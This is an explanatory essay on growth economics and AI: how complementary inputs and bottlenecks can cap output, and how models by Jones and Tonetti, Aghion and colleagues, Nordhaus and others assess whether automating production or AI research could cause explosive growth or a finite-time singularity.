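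If output is the product of two inputs, growth in one can offset stagnation in the other. With equal weights, output is Y = √A × √B, so a hundredfold increase in A raises output tenfold even if B never changes. This is a Cobb–Douglas function. *Artificial Intelligence*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, starts from a model of automation by the economist Joseph Zeira in which tasks combine this way, with weights that add up to 1. Both inputs are essential in the sense that output is zero if either is zero. But with any positive amount of B, output can grow without limit as A grows.

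The CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution", includes both of these as special cases:

Y = (aA^ρ + bB^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weights a and b add up to 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If A becomes 1% cheaper relative to B, cost-minimizing buyers raise the ratio of A to B by about σ%. Inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. As σ approaches 0, the function approaches the minimum. At σ = 1, ρ is 0, so the exponent 1/ρ is undefined. But the function approaches the product from both sides, so economists define its value there as the product, as with a removable singularity.

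The table uses equal weights and holds B at 1.

| How A and B combine | Y at A = 10 | Y at A = 1,000 | Y at A = 1,000,000 | Long-run growth of Y if A grows at rate g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.998 | 2.00 | 0 |
| σ = 1 (product) | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | g/2 |
| σ = 2 | 4.3 | 266 | About 250,000 | g |

The last column follows from a general rule. If B grows at rate h, output grows at sg + (1 − s)h, where s is A's share of the sum inside the brackets, aA^ρ/(aA^ρ + bB^ρ). When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so A's share shrinks towards zero as A outgrows B, and output growth falls towards h. When σ is above 1, A's share rises towards 1 and output growth approaches g. In a product (σ = 1), the shares never change. In the long run, stagnation in B therefore offsets exponential growth in A completely when σ is below 1, partly when σ equals 1, and not at all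 when σ is above 1.

### Stagnation and decline

A constant factor does not stop exponential growth in a product. If output is √A × √B, and A grows at 10% a year while B stays at 1, output grows at about 5% a year. To keep output constant, B has to shrink by about 10% a year. The required rate of decline depends on the exponents of A and B. If A has an exponent of 0.2 and B an exponent of 0.8, A's growth adds only about 2% a year to output, and B can cancel that by shrinking about 2.5% a year.

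Falling productivity per researcher could offset exponential growth in the number of researchers. The number of discoveries made each year is the number of researchers times the average number each one makes. If the number of researchers doubles every 20 years while the average halves in that time, discoveries arrive at a steady rate.

When σ is below 1 and B is shrinking, output eventually shrinks at B's rate, however fast A grows. When σ is above 1, B's decline makes almost no difference to output in the long run.

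When output is a product such as √A × √B, even an exponential decline in B can't cancel a finite-time singularity in A. Suppose A = 1/(10 − t), with t in years, and B halves every year. B is still about a thousandth of its starting value in year 10, so output still goes to infinity as t approaches 10. Output stays finite only if B falls to zero by year 10 at least as fast as 10 − t does.

### Amdahl's law and Baumol's cost disease

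Engineers and economists discovered the case of complements separately. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl warned that adding processors to a computer would help less than people hoped, because some parts of a program have to run one after another. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and extra processors can make half of the work run A times as fast. The job then takes 50/A + 50 hours, so it runs 2A/(1 + A) times as fast. That is 1.82 times with A = 10 and 1.998 times with A = 1,000, the same values as in the table's row for σ = 0.5.

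Under Amdahl's law, if the part of a job that takes a fraction p of the running time becomes A times as fast, the whole job becomes 1/(p/A + 1 − p) times as fast. As A grows, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 10 if p is 90% and 100 if p is 99%. A drug that needs five years of design and five years of trials would still take five years if the design took no time.

Amdahl's law assumes that people want the same job done sooner. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that they often use a faster machine for a larger job, such as a weather forecast on a finer grid. The amount of computation can then keep growing with A, even though the forecast takes as long as it did before.

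Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s, links wages and prices to uneven productivity growth. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes to perform a piece as it did in 1800. But the players' wages have risen along with everyone else's, since otherwise they would take other jobs. Concerts have therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

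In a simple example, an economy has 100 workers, each of whom can produce one unit of goods or one unit of services a year, and people want equal amounts of both. At first, 50 workers do each job, producing 50 units of each. If productivity in goods rises tenfold, about 9 workers can make 91 units of goods while the other 91 provide 91 units of services. Output is then 1.82 times its old level. It can't rise above twice that level, because 100 workers can provide at most 100 units of services. If productivity in goods rises by a factor of A, output is again multiplied by 2A/(1 + A). People want goods and services in fixed proportions, as in a minimum function, but because workers can change jobs, output follows the CES function with σ = 0.5.

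If productivity in goods grows at a steady 10% a year, total output grows at 5% a year at first, but at only 0.9% once goods productivity has risen tenfold. Productivity hasn't fallen in either sector, and people have more goods and more services. The apparent disease is the rise in services' share of spending from 50% to 91%.

### An argument that output stays finite

These examples suggest a general argument against a literal singularity in output. It has three premises:

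- Output needs more than one input.
- The inputs are complements, with σ below 1.
- At least one of the inputs stays finite at every date.

It follows that output also stays finite at every date. To prove this, let B be the input that stays finite. Because σ is below 1, ρ is negative. Since aA^ρ is positive, aA^ρ + bB^ρ is greater than bB^ρ. Raising both to the power 1/ρ, which is also negative, reverses the inequality, just as 3 is greater than 2 but 1/3 is less than 1/2. So

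Y < b^(1/ρ) × B.

The upper bound on output does not depend on A. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, output stays below 2B however large A becomes. With more than two inputs, a similar bound holds for each one.

Output therefore stays finite even if A has a finite-time singularity. If A = 1/(10 − t) and B = 1, then 2A/(1 + A) simplifies to 2/(11 − t). Output is 1 after nine years and approaches 2 as A goes to infinity in year 10. Earlier, A/(1 + A) was a bounded scale that hid a singularity by relabelling the same progress. Here it describes how much people can produce, so the finite value doesn't depend on a choice of scale.

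Someone who watched only output would not foresee the ceiling. Until year 10, output follows a hyperbola that would reach infinity in year 11 if it continued. Output's growth rate rises from 9% a year at the start to 100% a year just before growth stops.

The proof rules out infinite output when the elasticity σ is below 1, but the ceiling can be extremely high if σ is close to 1. With equal weights, the ceiling is B multiplied by 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 1.35 at σ = 0.3, 2 at σ = 0.5, 512 at σ = 0.9 and about 6 × 10^29 at σ = 0.99. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, and a singularity in A makes output infinite on the same date.

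### Infinitely productive software

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Stanford economists, estimates how high the ceiling would be for the US economy. Ord's equation for research comes from the same Charles Jones. Jones and Tonetti divide production into tasks and ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some of them and nothing else changed.

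The weights in a CES function are hard to observe, but in a competitive market an input's share of spending equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. Suppose the tasks that machines take over account for a share s of GDP. Infinite productivity reduces their term in the sum to zero, because ρ is negative, and leaves 1 − s of the original sum. GDP is then multiplied by

(1 − s)^(1/ρ) = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

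Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. If σ is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2%. If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain would be less than 1%.

They then consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. With σ = 0.3, infinite productivity in that third of the economy would raise GDP by 19% according to the paper's formula, although the paper prints 18%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also gives 19% for what appears to be the same calculation in a later essay by Jones.

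The table shows GDP as a multiple of its current level for several values of σ, and also includes a case where the automated work makes up 95% of GDP.

| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive work (a third) | 95% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 | 512 billion |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The software result is small for any σ up to 0.9, so it is fairly robust. The result for cognitive work is much more sensitive to σ, and with 95% of GDP it depends almost entirely on the value chosen.

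The calculation also leaves out what the replaced workers would do next. In the cognitive case, they earn half of all wages. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and were as productive there as the people already doing them, the labour in those jobs would double. With σ still at 0.3, the total gain would be about 48% instead of 19%. Retraining lawyers as electricians would take time, but a gain of 19% seems too low for the long run even if Jones and Tonetti are right about σ.

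### Evidence that tasks are complements

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer gives people 100 million times as many transistors as they had in the 1970s, yet they are not 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The modest productivity gain is good evidence against easy substitution. If computers had started with a weight of 4% in a CES function with σ = 2, a 100-million-fold increase would have multiplied output by about 160,000. But the modest gain is not evidence that σ is below 1, because with σ = 1, where the function becomes a product, and the same weight, output would only have doubled, which is less than income per person has actually grown since the early 1970s.

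Economists have more direct estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis that supports an average of 0.3, and two recent papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They regard these as upper limits on σ across tasks. When machines get cheaper, companies can change how much they do of each task, and they can also give machines tasks that people used to do. The estimates include both responses, while σ covers only the first.

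*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) adds estimates from nine industries in the United States and eleven European countries. It puts the elasticity of substitution at 0.54 between capital and labour, 0.82 between information technology and all other inputs, and 0.39 between software and all other inputs. All three are below 1, but the draft is preliminary and leaves out the information industry.

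They also explain why such estimates are hard to interpret. A company needs both dancing and code to make a video of a dance. Software might replace programmers within the coding task, or the company might use less dancing and more code. These are different kinds of substitution, and an estimate made without data on individual tasks mixes them. Jones and Tonetti avoid the problem by assuming that people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task. If they aren't, as when a surgeon and a surgical robot have to work together, the measured elasticity could be lower than the elasticity across tasks, and would no longer be an upper limit on it.

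Jones and Tonetti also use the share of income that goes to computers as evidence. When computers get cheaper, this share rises if σ is above 1, because people buy enough additional computers to more than offset the lower price. If σ is below 1, the share falls. In US private business, it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0%, although computing power has become vastly cheaper.

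The direction of the change supports them, but its size doesn't fit an elasticity of 0.3 very well. Suppose computing became 100 times cheaper relative to other inputs as the share fell from 4.3%. With an elasticity of 0.3 and a fixed set of uses, the share would have fallen to about 0.2%. A fall to 3.0% implies an elasticity of about 0.92, or 0.95 if computing became 1,000 times cheaper.

Jones and Tonetti's model can explain the difference because machines in it keep taking on new tasks, which pushes their share of income back up. Their elasticity of 0.3 describes a fixed set of tasks, but an estimate of what very cheap AI would eventually do for output also has to allow for new uses. If an elasticity of 0.92 held at every level of productivity, infinite productivity in a third of the economy would multiply GDP by about 100, compared with 1.19 at an elasticity of 0.3. The larger figure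 should not be treated as a forecast, because nobody knows whether new uses would keep appearing at the same pace.

Bontadini and colleagues find that software's share of income, unlike that of computers, has risen sharply in the United States since 2017. Most of the rise is in the industries that produce software, with only a modest increase elsewhere, so it may reflect a boom among a few AI developers more than easy substitution across the economy. The rise is still a reason not to rely on the falling computer share alone.

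Some estimates of the long-run elasticity are far higher. *Comment on Barnett 2025* describes a forecast that starts from the roughly 34% of tasks that people can do remotely. If AI increased the remote workforce a thousandfold, output would rise about 300-fold with an elasticity of 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold with an elasticity of 0.5. Barnett bases the optimistic value on the pandemic, when people suddenly moved many in-person tasks online, such as doctors' consultations. That shift isn't evidence that a thousand times as many online consultations would make up for a shortage of surgery.

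A better argument for a higher long-run value is that people can reorganise production so that it needs less of whatever is scarce. Online shops, for example, need fewer sales assistants than high-street shops for the same sales. Estimates from a decade or two of data may miss much of this reorganisation.

The CES function also assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is constant. Economists have measured σ only for the proportions of inputs that companies have used. It could be 0.5 today and either rise above 1 or fall towards zero when A is a million times larger. As with the growth laws for a single quantity, whether output has a ceiling depends on a range that nobody has observed.

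### Whether the slow input has to stay slow

The weakest premise is that some essential input stays finite, at least if that input is human labour. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the essential inputs are tasks, which either people or machines can perform. They list tasks that seem likely to need people for decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. These tasks would still be essential if machines learned to do them, but the number of people would no longer limit how much of this work could be done.

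Machines could remove the ceiling without being good at the slow task. Suppose B is the work of people, fixed at 1, plus 0.01 × A, so that machines are a hundredth as effective at the slow task as at the fast one. The table shows output with equal weights and σ = 0.5.

| A | Output if only people can supply B | Output if machines can help |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 22 |
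| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | About 19,800 |

In the last column, output eventually grows as fast as A, even though the tasks are as complementary as before, and it would have a finite-time singularity if A did. At A = 10 the two cases differ by only 9%, so early data would be little help in telling which one applies.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises Jones and Tonetti for assuming that new ideas raise productivity across all tasks according to a fixed pattern, when real companies have strong reasons to aim their research at the tasks that hold them back. He also suggests adding digital workers, whose number would grow with investment, to the people and machines in the model. He concedes that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) does contain a model in which machines eventually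 take over every task even though the tasks are complements.

Replacing people with AI might only expose another limit. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects bottlenecks to remain after 2030 but thinks most will be more like energy limits than labour shortages. Conversable Economist points to land and natural resources, which AI can't create. The premise that an input stagnates is much harder to deny for inputs like these, but the ceiling they impose may also be much higher. A shortage of electricians could hold back construction this year, while the energy reaching the Earth from the sun is thousands of times what people now use.

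## Whether bottlenecks prevent or only delay an explosion of economic output

When Jones and Tonetti estimated what infinitely productive software would do to GDP, they held the set of automated tasks fixed, so the remaining tasks put a ceiling on output. But machines keep taking over new tasks, as they did with threshing, then operating lifts, then much of the work of travel agents. If this continues for ever, output may have no ceiling, and its growth depends on how quickly the bottlenecks disappear.

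### Steady growth with almost everything automated

Growth doesn't have to speed up as machines take over more of the work. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one version of their model, machines end up doing nearly everything while output grows at a constant rate.

The mechanism is easiest to see when the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5. If all tasks are equally important, 1/output is then proportional to the sum of 1/(amount done) over all tasks, much as total time under Amdahl's law is the sum of the times for each part. Once machines are plentiful, their tasks add little to the sum, and the tasks that people do determine output. Suppose machines take over half of those tasks. People's tasks then contribute half as many terms to the sum, and each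 term is half as large because the same workforce does twice as much of each remaining task. The sum falls to a quarter, so output quadruples.

If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks every year, output grows at about 2% a year. After 300 years, people do only 5% of the original tasks, and growth is still 2%. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, workers continue to earn about two thirds of all income because the few tasks they still do are the scarce and expensive ones.

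This balance requires automation to be the only kind of progress. If machines also improve at tasks they already do, growth, capital's share of income, or both tend to rise. In another simulation, capital's share stays constant for 150 years while growth keeps accelerating.

### Two kinds of growth explosion

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite at every date, as with a double exponential. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, as with a hyperbola. They think Kurzweil expects a Type I explosion and Vinge a Type II, although Vinge later said that a singularity need not involve anything infinite.

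Fully automating goods production gives a Type I explosion. Output is then A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A is what each unit of machinery produces in a year. Suppose A starts at 0.4 and grows at 2% a year, people invest 20% of output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. Output at first grows at 2 + (20 × 0.4) − 5 = 5% a year. A doubles every 35 years, so growth rises to 13% after 35 years and 29% after 70.

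Complete automation of research can give a Type II explosion, even if people still make all the goods. Machines now produce ideas, so

dA/dt = K × A^φ,

where A is the stock of ideas and φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. People produce output A × L, and part of it becomes new machines. With suitable units and no depreciation, the growth rate of A is K × A^(φ−1), and the growth rate of K is A/K. Multiplying the two cancels K and leaves A^φ. Aghion and colleagues show that A eventually grows faster than K if φ is positive, so the square of A's growth rate exceeds A^φ, and the growth rate itself exceeds A^(φ/2). A therefore outruns a power law with r = 1 + φ/2, which has a finite-time singularity.

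The result depends on φ being positive, meaning that each idea makes the next one easier to find. Jones and Tonetti use φ = −2, from earlier research on how ideas get harder to find. With that value and a constant population, the same equations make the stock of ideas grow linearly, so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero and there is no explosion, even though machines do all the research. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) similarly concludes that fully automating production robustly raises growth, but automating research alone may not.

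If σ is 1, so that output is a product of task inputs, even partial automation can produce a singularity. Suppose machines do half the tasks in both production and research. With φ = 1/2, output becomes infinite in finite time if doubling the stock of ideas raises output by more than 41%, holding capital and labour fixed. With φ = −2, doubling the stock would have to raise output more than eightfold. If σ is below 1, as most of the evidence suggests, output explodes in these examples only if machines can do every task.

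### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looks for early signs of an explosion in US data. For him, the key question is how easily information can replace conventional inputs. Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of the simulations, in which the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, capital's share of income rises, so growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation is constant. The same 10% improvement adds 3 percentage points to growth when capital's share is 30%, and 9 points when it is 90%.

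The table lists what Nordhaus expected to see if such an explosion were approaching.

| Expected sign | Present in US data? |
|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share of their income on information goods | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No, it slowed |
| Prices of investment goods fall ever faster relative to wages | No |
| The capital stock rises rapidly relative to output | No |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Rising, but slowly |
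| Computers and software become a larger part of the capital stock | Yes |
| Wage growth speeds up | No |

Wages are on the list because a large increase in machines makes each worker more valuable when machines replace workers easily but not perfectly. Futurism counts two of the seven signs as present, and Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* calls the rise in capital's share modest. Nordhaus's 2021 version still concludes that the singularity is not near, which *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* interprets as not before 2100.

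Later data strengthen one of the two positive signs. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of income in US private business at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. At that pace it would still take almost 150 years to reach 100%, but the pace would not stay constant if economic output were about to explode.

A larger problem is that the tests assume a particular route to an explosion. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth explodes only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1. But growth can also explode when tasks are complements, because machines take over more and more of them, and capital's share need not rise. In one version of Jones and Tonetti's model, income becomes infinite while capital's share settles near 36%, so the test of capital's share would miss the explosion. Productivity growth is a better sign because it has to accelerate in any explosion of income, but the acceleration may not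 be noticeable until late in the process.

### Ideas, machines and money for research

Jones and Tonetti model automation as a feedback loop. New ideas make machines much better and people slightly better at every task. Companies automate a task once machines cost less than workers, so both better machines and higher wages lead to more automation. Automation raises output, and a fixed share of output funds research, which produces more ideas. The tasks are strong complements, with σ = 0.3.

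Jones and Tonetti set the model's parameters using data on past automation. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in an industry and estimate how many of those tasks had been automated by each decade. By this estimate, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so about 1.7% of the remaining tasks went to machines each year. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and their results are sensitive to it. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation had been half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that figure would drop to 0.1 percentage points.

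The history can't show what happens to the last few tasks, so they simulate three endings.

If people must always do some essential tasks, those tasks eventually limit the growth of the whole economy. Growth falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve, and almost all income goes to labour. Some tasks could stay with people even if machines were able to do them, because customers may want a human being. Trammell and Korinek give childcare, sport and religious services as examples. If people also insisted on having these services in nearly fixed proportion to everything else, their preferences would limit measured output.

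Once machines can do every task, they can build more machines without human help while also improving. If they reach that point by some finite date, income becomes infinite in finite time.

In the third ending, which Jones and Tonetti use as their baseline, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth may then explode or settle at a constant rate, depending on how strong the feedback loop is.

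### The two calibrations

In one calibration, AI continues the historical pattern of the whole private business sector. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. The table gives results for the baseline ending. Φ, explained below, measures the loop's strength.

| | Historical pattern | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' improvement each year, relative to people's | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
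| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Eventual outcome | Growth approaches 19% a year | Infinite income before 2060 |

If the historical pattern continues, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with steady 2% growth. With machines that improve like computers, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

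The year 2060 is not a forecast, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, whereas US income per person has grown at about 2% a year since the nineteenth century, according to Jones. If all machines began today to improve as computers do, the model would put the explosion roughly 40 years from now. Jones is also still revising the numbers, and in slides from May 2026 raised the fast calibration's growth rate in 2040 from 9.6% to 13%.

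Under the historical pattern, the three endings look the same for the next 75 years, partly because automation is slow. People still do about 19% of tasks, and at the measured pace of 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, that share would not fall to 3% until about 2130. An economy in which the last 3% of tasks always need people would look ordinary for most of that time. Current data therefore can't show which ending is coming, but they are more useful for distinguishing the two calibrations, since growth of 6% in 2030 would be hard to miss.

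### How strongly the loop feeds back

Φ is the percentage by which income per person eventually rises when total output rises by 1%. In the historical calibration, 1% more output pays for 1% more research. Because ideas get harder to find, the extra research raises the stock of ideas by only about a third of a per cent. But each 1% increase in the stock of ideas raises income by about 2.85%, mostly through better machines and more automation, so one pass through this feedback loop raises income by about 0.95%.

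That 0.95% pays for more research, which adds another 0.95 × 0.95%, and so on. The series 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + ... adds up to 19. The model assumes that population grows at 1% a year, which adds 1% to output each year before any feedback, so income per person eventually grows at 19% a year. If Φ is 1 or more, the series has no finite sum, and growth explodes as long as population is growing. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes even if population is constant.

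Each pass through the loop adds slightly less than the one before, so the historical calibration gives sustained long-run growth only if the population keeps growing. If population growth stopped, the same formula would give long-run growth of zero instead of 19%. Under the United Nations' projections, population growth ends long before the simulated economy's growth rate approaches 19%.

A small change in one input can also push Φ past 1, such as raising capital's long-run share of income from 36% to 38%, or φ from −2 to −1.8. A January 2026 draft by Jones and Tonetti put returns above the threshold based on historical patterns, but by March the figure was 0.95. Their estimate of the extra income in 2060 changed much less, from 19% to 13%. The model is therefore far more informative about the next few decades than about whether income ever becomes infinite.

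To explain the speed of the fast calibration, Jones and Tonetti replace the economy with a single power law in which r equals Φ. The formula t* = 1/((r − 1)g) then gives 1/(1.06 × 0.042), which they report as 23 years, compared with about 40 in the full simulation. They call the shortcut rough because the full model has two quantities that build up over time, capital and ideas. The gap of roughly 17 years is a reason for caution about other singularity dates that come from fitting a single equation to a system with several variables.

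### Whether the model automates too slowly

One objection is that σ should be higher. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), other calibrated models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67, and the paper itself uses 0.61. This looks like a decisive difference. Jones and Tonetti show that Φ is roughly

(people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output.

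With σ at 0.3, Φ is (0.5% + 1.43 × 1.7%)/3%, or about 1. With σ at 0.61, the multiplier rises from 1.43 to 2.56 and Φ becomes about 1.6, so even the historical pattern would lead to an explosion.

But σ can't be changed alone without contradicting the record of past growth, because a higher σ implies that past automation produced more growth. At σ = 0.3, automation already accounts for slightly more than all the growth in labour's effective productivity since 1950. At σ = 0.5, everything else that affects productivity, including people's own skill, would have had to get worse by at least 0.9% a year for seven decades, which is hard to believe. Someone who prefers a higher σ should probably also conclude that ChatGPT overestimated past automation, and the two corrections largely cancel. With σ at 0.61 and automation half as fast, Φ is about 0.9. The more important disagreement is whether AI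 will automate faster than earlier machines did.

Coey argues that the calibration might miss recent changes, because it relies on four decades or more of data, while the reasons for expecting something new come mostly from the past three to five years. He doubts that the parameters for research will stay fixed, because AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ. If φ rose from −2 to −1 and nothing else changed, Φ would be about 1.4 on the historical pattern. Growth in the model would then explode, but the one-equation shortcut, starting from 2% growth, puts the singularity more than a century away.

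A general-purpose robot would make more difference. In the model, machines get better at all tasks at the same rate but start from very different levels, so they take over tasks one after another, with a long tail of difficult ones. A robot that could learn almost any job would take over much of that tail within a few years. Once people were no longer essential to any task, it would no longer matter how strongly human and machine work complement each other, and only non-human bottlenecks would remain. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which a growth singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

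Full automation might also arrive without any sudden improvement in robots. Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines could do all human work at some cost, however high, rising wages would eventually make them worth building. In their example, this happens once capital per worker passes a threshold proportional to the price of a robot that can replace one worker. If equipment receives a third of income, the threshold is half that price. Suppose capital per worker is $200,000 and grows at 2% a year. Companies start building robots after 46 years if a robot costs $1 million, and after 161 years if it costs $10 million. The higher price delays the change by 115 years but doesn't prevent it. The argument fails only if no machine can do some essential tasks at any price, or if customers won't accept a machine doing them.

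Jones argues from history that the transition will be slow. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and US growth stayed at about 2% throughout. Self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 race that showed they could work. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but radiologists are now more numerous and better paid because their work involves more than reading scans. Jones concludes that machines must take over the vast majority of weak links before growth accelerates.

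These examples are good evidence that the last part of a job can take much longer to automate than the first. They are weaker evidence about a technology that learns many jobs at once, since electricity couldn't learn jobs and the early driving systems could only drive. Jones himself expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He says growth "could indeed explode", but slowly, so he and his critics disagree more about when it might happen than about whether it could.

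A scarce resource could still prevent an explosion after machines have replaced people. Trammell and Korinek consider land, with a fixed supply and a 5% share of income. If land and other inputs are multiplied together to give output, full automation no longer produces super-exponential growth. Technology that improves at 1% a year would then produce steady growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% when capital's share of income is a third. If land is instead a strong complement to other inputs, adding capital eventually stops producing growth. They expect no such limit soon, because natural resources receive less than 5% of income and that share isn't noticeably rising.

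### What "infinite income" means

"Infinite income" in Jones and Tonetti's model is a finite-time singularity, meaning that income per person is finite at every date before t* and grows without bound as t* approaches. The singularity is a property of the equations. Jones and Tonetti describe their simulations as inherently speculative and the calibration that produces the infinity as extreme.

Taken literally, their one-equation shortcut becomes implausible close to the singularity. Income first passes ten times its starting level about two years before the singularity, and 100 times about two months before. Going from 100 to 1,000 times then takes only about eight weeks. The equations allow this growth because money spent on research or machinery has an effect at once. As in Ord's models of AI research, a fixed delay before every improvement took effect would keep income finite.

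The earlier part of the path is less implausible. In the same shortcut, income doubles in the first 12 years, and by then its growth rate has also roughly doubled, to almost 9% a year. No large economy at the technological frontier has sustained growth that fast, but several poorer countries have come close while catching up.

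## Whether compute, experiments and coordination limit automated AI research

Slow inputs can hold back fast ones, but quantities that drive each other's growth can also create a singularity. Let x grow according to dx/dt = xy. If y stays at 1, x grows exponentially, as e^t. If y grows as e^t independently of x, x grows as a double exponential, as in Kurzweil's model. But if x also drives y, so that dy/dt = xy, and both start at 1, they stay equal. Each then follows the square law, dx/dt = x², and equals 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

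A low starting value for y delays the singularity but does not prevent it. Because x and y always rise by equal amounts, the difference between them stays constant. If x starts at 1 and y at 0.01, x grows by only about 1% per unit of time at first, yet both become infinite at t = 4.65.

In AI research, x could be the quality of algorithms and y the number of researchers. A better algorithm can increase the number of artificial researchers, but not the number of human ones.

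### More researchers on the same chips

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI research could form a feedback loop without any new chips. Once AI systems can do everything human AI researchers do, better algorithms let a company run more of these systems on the hardware it already has. The additional systems then find still better algorithms. Ideas also get harder to find, so progress speeds up only if research effort grows faster than the difficulty.

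The outcome depends on the returns to software research, r, defined as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research, Q, doubles. Efficiency is therefore proportional to Q^r. With a fixed number of chips, AI systems do research at a rate proportional to their efficiency, so dQ/dt is also proportional to Q^r. This is the same power law as before, and it has a finite-time singularity if r is above 1.

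The table shows estimates of r from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The last column applies the power law to each central estimate, assuming that researchers never duplicate each other's work and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| Evidence | Returns | Range | Years to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | None |
| Mainly the computing power needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 23 |
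| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 9 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 7.5 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.6 |

Eth and Davidson's own range is 1 to 4. Most of the central estimates favour an explosion, but only one range in the table lies entirely above 1. The estimates also come from research done by people, and the returns may differ when AI systems do the research.

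### Several research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the loop to a network of research sectors. Discoveries in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research in all of them. Growth explodes if these loops together overcome diminishing returns.

With two sectors, software and chips for example, the condition is short enough to write out. Suppose that 1% better software speeds up progress in software by a% and progress in chips by c%, while 1% better chips speed up progress in software by b% and progress in chips by d%. If a and d are below 1, neither sector can explode alone. Together they explode if

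b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d).

If a is 0.6 and d is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.2. When b and c are both 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.25 and growth has a finite-time singularity. If c drops to 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.15 and growth in both sectors slows. If c is zero, no value of b produces a singularity, because better software no longer leads to better chips.

For larger networks, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states the condition with a matrix, a table of each quantity's effect on the progress of every other. Growth accelerates by itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies growth, is above 1. In the opening example, the eigenvalue is 2 when x and y drive each other and 1 when y is fixed.

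An AI company can spend its revenue on chips, use them to train better models, and earn more revenue from those models. This economic loop doesn't require better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues note that it is already happening at individual companies, though investors still provide most of the money. They expect loops through the wider economy to be slower than the software loop.

In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, a singularity arrives within six years. It requires full automation of software research but only 5% automation in other sectors. Six years is much shorter than the roughly 40 years in Jones and Tonetti's fast calibration, but Jones and Tonetti start with people still doing many essential tasks, whereas the six years begin only after software research no longer needs people.

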